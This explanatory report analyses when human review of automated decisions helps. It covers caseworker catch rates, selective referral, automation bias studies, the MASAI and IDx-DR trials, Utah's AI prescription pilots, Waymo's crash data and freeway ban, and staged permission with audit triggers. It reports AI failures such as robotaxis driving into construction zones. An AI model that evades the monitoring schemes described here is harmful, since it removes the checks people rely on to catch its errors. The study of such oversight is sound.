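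Managers can also discourage overrides by punishing mistaken ones more than wrong approvals. If they treated the two equally, caseworkers would probably catch more errors but also make more false overrides. EDPS argues that reviewers can act freely only if they don't fear consequences for overriding, but it cites no trial of such protection. The agency could at least make changing an output as quick as approving one, since even a little extra typing reduced objections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

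### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Selective referral is meant to focus reviewers' time on the cases where errors are most likely. The system handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built such a system to find animals in wildlife photographs. The method has four steps:

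1. The developer collects cases with known answers, along with the AI's score and a person's decision for each.
2. The developer chooses a range of scores to refer. In the photographs, a score near 0 meant "no animal" and a score near 1 meant "animal", so the doubtful cases lay in between.
3. A program tries every possible range and calculates how accurate the AI and the person would be together. It keeps the most accurate range that doesn't refer more cases than staff can handle.
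4. In use, the AI scores each new case and refers it if the score falls within that range.

On the photographs, an individual person was right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. They often failed on different images, so accuracy would have been 99.4% if every image had gone to whichever of them got it right.

Suppose the benefits agency has 10,000 minutes to review 10,000 claims, enough to fully check 2,000 of them. In a full check, a caseworker catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs. The software makes 500 errors, and 350 of them are among the 2,000 claims to which it assigns the lowest confidence.

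| Claims that get a full check | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left in all 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 2,000 at random | 100 | 60 | 38 | 478 |
| The 2,000 least certain | 350 | 210 | 33 | 323 |
| The 2,000 least certain, when the software is confidently wrong | 50 | 30 | 39 | 509 |

With the same staff time, referral removes about eight times as many errors as random checking, after subtracting the errors that caseworkers add. Doubtful claims may be harder for people too, but even if caseworkers caught only 30% of the errors among them, 428 errors would remain, fewer than with random checks. Caseworkers would also know that about one referred claim in six contains an error, which should keep them more alert than when almost everything they check is right.

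The last row shows what happens when the software's confidence scores are misleading. Suppose someone enters an outdated rent limit for one city. The software assigns complete confidence to the resulting decisions, so most of the wrong refusals never reach a person. Caseworkers spend the same number of hours reviewing claims that were nearly all decided correctly, and the agency ends up slightly worse off than if they had checked nothing.

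The agency could guard against this by moving 200 of its 2,000 checks to a random sample of the high-confidence claims. It would normally expect about 4 errors in that sample, but about 11 after the mistake with the rent limit. That increase would be enough to prompt an investigation. The agency could also refer any claim with conflicting documents to a reviewer, whatever the software's confidence level. EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low, but points out that people usually review samples after the decisions have taken effect.

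### What to tell the reviewer about a referred case

Two experiments suggest that people judge a referred case differently than they would have without an AI, contrary to the usual assumption in calculations like these.

Bondi and colleagues showed participants 80 photographs that the AI had referred to humans, chosen so that its predictions were right only half the time. For each photograph, participants were told that the AI had deferred to them, what it had predicted, both or neither. They were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when told neither. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. On this evidence, an agency should tell the caseworker that the software was unsure, but not what it would have decided.

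*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a study of 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians treated fictionalised versions of real patients with acute breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the AI deferred to the clinician in place of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

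| Conditions for which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatment, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without an AI. Some may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions that the AI did mention. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference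 properly.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline from 62%, but it can't easily explain why withholding a prediction changed only one of the two kinds of error.

The two results may differ because the photograph task involved one question, which the AI either answered or left open, whereas the hospital AI answered some questions about a patient and not others. Benefits software that fills in income and household size but leaves the rent blank is like the hospital AI. The agency might do better to refer the whole claim to a reviewer with every figure unconfirmed, though neither experiment tested that.

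### Two frameworks and the evidence behind them

EDPS (2025) and Gaube and colleagues (2026) both treat human review as one safeguard among several and say that putting a person in place isn't enough. EDPS lists measures an organisation can adopt, while Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for working out who should watch what. They distinguish between staff who correct single outputs, developers who look for patterns over time, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. For each role, they ask whether the necessary information is available and whether the person can notice it, interpret it and intervene.

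The 2026 framework would be more useful for finding a gap in the agency's arrangements. For example, if caseworkers see only single claims, it would prompt the agency to ask who is looking for bias across thousands of claims. EDPS gives more practical help to a manager who has already found the gap.

| Measure | EDPS | Gaube and colleagues | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement before the output | Suggested where time allows | No specific measure | Mixed |
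| Explanations | Recommended, with warnings | May be necessary, but limited in effect | Mixed, with some harm |
| Planted errors | Recommended | No specific measure | No detection figures given |
| Second reader | Recommended | Tasks shared between people, with clear roles | Depends on independence and on the rule for disagreements |
| Enough time | Recommended | Part of designing the organisation | Indirect: people under time pressure stay closer to the AI's answer |
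| Protection for overriding | Recommended | Authority and willingness to act | No trial cited |
| Referral of doubtful cases | Recommended | Experts may review borderline cases | Some benefit, with side effects |

A lack of experiments isn't a reason to reject a measure. It's clear without a trial that a caseworker can't read a file in ten seconds, but an agency can't assume that more time will increase the share of errors she catches by any particular amount. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This showed that people could use it to describe oversight, but didn't show that oversight then caught more errors. They acknowledge that standard methods may be inadequate for testing whether oversight works.

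### A test before launch

An agency can still measure its own reviewers, as Green would require it to do before adopting a tool. It could run the following test on closed claims, so that no household's money depends on the result:

1. An auditor establishes the right answer for each claim, checking with the household where the file isn't enough.
2. The software processes the claims. The agency keeps the software's real errors and adds planted ones of the same kinds only if it needs more.
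3. The agency randomly decides which claims each caseworker sees with the software's output and which without it. Caseworkers use the normal screen and have the normal time and caseload.
4. If the agency wants to test a remedy, such as a warning light, it adds the remedy to a random share of the claims with output.
5. Before looking at the results, the agency writes down the catch rate and false override rate that would justify the review.
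6. An analyst who doesn't manage the reviewers calculates both rates and breaks them down by type of error and group of claimants.

The agency can use the margin-of-error formula given earlier to work out how many errors the test needs. If it has no idea what the catch rate is, it should assume 50%, which requires the largest sample. Estimating the catch rate to within 10 percentage points then takes about 96 reviews of wrong outputs, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 384.

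Those figures assume that every review is independent, but some caseworkers will miss many more errors than others because they are more careless. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each caseworker sees and ρ measures how similar one caseworker's results are. If each caseworker sees 10 errors and ρ is 0.1, the agency needs 1.9 times as many errors, or about 180, which 18 caseworkers could review. Comparing two designs, or two groups of claimants, would take at least that many errors for each.

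At the software's normal error rate of 5%, those 180 errors would be spread over 3,600 claims, which would take 300 hours to review at five minutes each. If the agency planted enough errors to reach 20%, it would need 900 claims and 75 hours, but caseworkers would soon notice that mistakes were common. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that the design of an experiment can bias the people in it and change the measured effect. An agency that doesn't have time for the longer test should treat the catch rate from the shorter one as probably too high.

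The agency should measure the false override rate as carefully as the catch rate. If 9,500 of 10,000 outputs are correct, misjudging the false override rate by one percentage point throws off the estimated number of errors per round by 95, while misjudging the catch rate by 10 points throws it off by 50. The agency needs at least 750 reviews of correct outputs to measure a false override rate of about 2% to within one point, and more if caseworkers differ widely.

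If caseworkers' false override rate is 2%, they need a catch rate of 38%. A measured rate of 50%, give or take 10 points, would just clear that threshold. If the measured rate were 45% with the same margin, the true rate could be below 38%, and the agency would have to test more claims. For the claims that caseworkers decided without the software's output, the agency can also compare how many errors they and the software made.

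## When a system may decide alone

An agency that tests its caseworkers may find that their review makes decisions worse. It could then improve the review, or drop it and let the software decide. The agency can't make that choice on error counts alone when a person should answer for the decision, as a judge does for a prison sentence. For routine matters such as a housing payment, the agency needs evidence, from enough cases to rule out chance, that the software does at least as well without a reviewer.

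### The catch rate a reviewer needs

As before, e is the software's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. Review reduces errors only if she removes more than she adds:

**e × c > (1 − e) × f**

Dividing by e gives the catch rate she has to exceed:

**c > f(1 − e) / e**

With the 2% false override rate used earlier, a reviewer would have to catch more than 38% of errors to reduce the total number of mistakes when the software is wrong in 5% of cases. If the software's error rate is below f / (1 + f), where f is the false override rate, review adds mistakes even when the reviewer catches every error. That threshold is just under 2% here, so the same reviewer would add mistakes if the software were wrong in 1% of cases. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces mistakes only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1 in 200 correct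 outputs.

The answer changes if some errors do more harm than others. Let w be the harm of an error that the software makes, as a multiple of the harm of an error that the reviewer adds. Her corrections then count w times over, and she needs:

**c > f(1 − e) / (e × w)**

Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as paying someone who doesn't qualify. A caseworker who reviews refusals corrects wrongful refusals and adds mistaken payments, so w is 5. If she reviews awards, she corrects mistaken payments and adds wrongful refusals, so w is 1/5.

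| Share of reviewed outputs that are wrong | Catch rate needed if all errors are equal | Catch rate needed for refusals (w = 5) | Catch rate needed for awards (w = 1/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 38% | 7.6% | None is enough |
| 1% | None is enough | 39.6% | None is enough |

At a 5% error rate, almost any reviewer of refusals does some good, but nobody should review awards. Under California's law on health insurers, software may likewise approve care, but only a professional may deny it. The factor of five is a judgement about how much hardship matters, so the agency should publish and defend it.

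The condition also leaves out staff time. A caseworker who catches 50% of errors exceeds the 38% threshold, but over 10,000 claims she removes 250 errors and adds 190. Her reviews take more than 800 hours, or about 14 hours for each of the net 60 errors avoided.

### People with AI against either alone

Few organisations have measured c and f, so it helps to know how people and AI have performed together elsewhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, as Hedges' g, so that results measured on different scales could be combined. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to outperform either alone when the person was better.

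Most of those experiments used AI older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results.

| Average difference (g) | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

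Newer models have not closed the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the two analyses don't show that the gap has widened either. The 2026 analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, and because these take time to publish, few can have tested the strongest current models.

Comparison with the better of the two is a strict test, because the researchers could identify the better one after seeing the results, whereas an organisation doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included an AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments.

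People and AI did relatively well when they divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments. In a benefits office, the software could apply the income rules while a caseworker phones households whose paperwork is incomplete. The caseworker would then be doing something the software can't do, instead of approving its outputs.

### One radiologist instead of two

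In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an arrangement in which an AI scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

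Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

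| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if it raised interval cancers by no more than 20%. They estimated a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the arrangement passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. There is stronger evidence that screening with AI found a larger share of cancers, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

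In the trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI decided alone only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The trial therefore justifies letting the AI decide when one radiologist is enough. Whether it could clear the lowest-risk women without any radiologist would have to be tested separately.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Software already gives some patients a screening result that no clinician has checked. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks for this damage in photographs taken by staff in an ordinary doctor's office. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

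Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software in ten primary care clinics, with 819 patients in the main analysis. Experts at a specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses using more detailed images. The software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. The pass marks, fixed in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

Software that misses 13% of patients with eye disease can still find more cases than eye doctors would, because many people with diabetes never have the yearly eye examination they need. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have eye disease and that only half of all patients would visit an eye doctor. A perfect eye doctor would find 50 cases, while software that tests everyone would find 87.

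The design also limits what the software decides. Patients who test positive are referred to a specialist, so the software decides alone only when the result is negative and the patient is sent home. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch some of the cases the software missed. A later test would come too late for a missed stroke, so the same accuracy would not justify leaving the doctor out.

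### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The state waived the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health problems, then either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start new treatments or renew controlled drugs. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human checks in stages:

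| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

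These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, both it and the physician could approve a dangerous renewal. The state has begun an independent review. The published figures are also not compared with ordinary renewals, which doctors often approve without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic's proposal points out. The protocol's benchmarks include the rate of agreement but set no pass mark for it, unlike the eye-screening trial.

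The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme, warning that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the agreement is a controlled test and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. This reply answers the objection only for the first stage. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five people overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

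Utah handled a later pilot differently. Since October 2026, the company Nolla has used AI to prescribe eight acne creams and gels, including to patients without an earlier prescription. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, they check prescriptions afterwards, once a week, and after that they check at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the checks, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

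### What a clean record can prove

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah's regulators had heard of no serious safety incident (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). How reassuring that is depends on how many cases the pilot had handled.

If each case has a chance p of a serious failure, the chance of n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time satisfies:

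(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

Under the rule of three, after n trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that the event's rate is below about 3/n. If none of the first 250 Utah patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages does, the limit falls to 0.24%, or 240 serious harms in 100,000 renewals. The stages can expose a badly flawed system, but they can't show that one is safe enough for a whole state.

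Road deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to match human drivers with 95% confidence. Other tests take longer:

| What the test should establish | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
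|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot prove a car's safety before it goes on sale. The calculations also assume that future miles resemble past ones, so some of the old miles no longer count as evidence when a company rewrites its software or starts operating in a snowy city.

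### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analysed its 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Crashes with serious injuries or worse were 95% rarer, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That distance is long enough to show a clear difference in injuries, but deaths are harder to judge because, at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three over the same distance.

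The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in four cities. Companies must report even trivial contacts, so the institute counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' for those crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

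Both analyses count crashes that Waymo's cars may not have caused. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider (*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*).

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Highway 101 in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

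Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. On 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars in June to correct the software, and returned to freeways in July. It had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses displaying their stop signals, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

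The crash figures and the ban are compatible. A car that speeds through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, although the next car to do so might kill a road worker. Good results on city streets are also weak evidence about freeways, where cars travel faster and a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

### How safe is safe enough

A regulator could demand that driverless cars never crash, that they beat the average driver, or that they match a careful one. According to Kalra and Paddock's figures, alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If a careful driver avoided all of these and none of them overlapped, her rate would be a little under half the average. The rule of three then gives the distance each standard requires:

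| Standard | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal crashes | 0 | No distance is enough |
| 90% safer than the average driver | 0.11 | 2.75 billion |
| As safe as a careful driver | About 0.5 | About 590 million |
| As safe as the average driver | 1.09 | 275 million |

Demanding no crashes is a zero-risk rule, and it would keep cars that save lives off the road. Matching the average human driver is too low a standard for some passengers, because the average includes drunk drivers. A sober, attentive driver who switched to a car only slightly safer than average would put herself in more danger. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. Waymo probably meets it for injuries on the streets it has driven. Even if careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average,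 Waymo's rate, at 82% below the average, would be 64% below theirs.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues against requiring autonomous vehicles to be nearly perfect before they go on sale. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled cars that go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and become 90% safer by 2035. In their model, these cars save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, but only 580,000 if regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They tried 500 scenarios, and according to RAND's summary of the full report, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term.

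The result depends largely on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If a small fleet could learn almost as quickly, waiting to expand it would cause fewer additional deaths. Kalra favours something between the two policies, because a public backlash after an early crash could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and said he had no influence on the research.

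Averages also don't show how failures cluster. Suppose each of 4,000 human drivers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake on any day. About four will make one each day, and hundreds will almost never make one on the same day. Now suppose 4,000 cars share software with a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a fault that affects them all. The average is still four failures a day, but they happen 4,000 at a time, which no hospital could handle. Shared software lets a company repair every car at once, though Waymo's return to construction zones shows that a repair can also fail in every car.

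The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A passenger gains a faster trip on the freeway, while the danger in a construction zone falls mainly on the workers there. This objection is weaker on city streets, since Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

Critics also distrust Waymo's own figures. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, quoted in Infobae, argues that companies can use summary statistics as public relations, to play down unusual failures and minor incidents. The IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo did, so manipulation is an unlikely explanation. But its researchers could calculate a rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Other companies don't have to publish theirs, so nobody can run the same check on them. A regulator that wants to base permission on crash rates should require the mileage from every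 company.

These replies support expanding in steps, with independent data and a limit on how many people one fault can affect, rather than waiting for perfection.

### Permission in stages

A regulator or an agency can let a system decide alone in the conditions where it has proved itself and keep people involved elsewhere. For the benefits agency, a sensible start would be awards to employees whose payslips, tax records and applications all agree. Refusals and self-employed claimants would stay with caseworkers. The agency could then proceed as follows:

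| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test | Caseworkers, without seeing the software's output | An audit finds that the software does no more harm through errors than caseworkers do |
| Approval | Caseworkers, who approve or change each output | Review fails the break-even condition, even after attempts to improve it |
| Full check afterwards | The software, with a check of every decision within days | Serious errors stay below a limit fixed in advance |
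| Random checks | The software, with an audited sample | None, but the agency restores review if a trigger goes off |

A system should move to the next stage on the basis of its results. The Doctronic agreement defines its stages by number of patients, so the system could reach the required count without anyone learning much. Two other companies with Utah pilots need the regulator's written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. That rule is better if the regulator has set a pass mark and doesn't rely only on the company's reviewers.

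The trigger for restoring full human review should also be a number. Suppose the software normally gets 1% of these decisions wrong and an auditor re-decides 200 random ones each quarter, so she would expect to find about 2 errors. If the agency restores full review whenever she finds 6 or more, it will do so needlessly in fewer than 2% of quarters. If the error rate jumps to 5%, she has a 94% chance of finding at least 6 in the next sample. A rise to 2% would set off the trigger in only about one quarter in five. To detect a rise that small more reliably, the agency would have to combine the results of several quarters or pay for a larger sample.

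A quarterly sample can also come too late. The agency should watch for faster signals, such as a sudden rise in successful appeals or in one city's refusals. Some events should bring back human review without a count of errors, including a death, a change in the eligibility rules or a major software update. California's motor vehicle department acted on a handful of incidents in which nobody was hurt. That was reasonable because the same failure had returned after a repair.

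The response to a failure can be limited to the part of the work where it happened. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the department can restrict part of a company's service, so it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The benefits agency could likewise return one city's housing claims to caseworkers after a mistake with a rent limit, and let the software keep handling the rest.

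An agency can restore human review only if it still has people who can do it. A full check of 10,000 claims a year takes more than 800 hours, and an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't supply those hours in the week a trigger goes off. Any remaining caseworkers may be out of practice. The agency could have them decide a small random share of claims without the software, which would maintain their skills and let it measure a current human error rate to compare with the software's.
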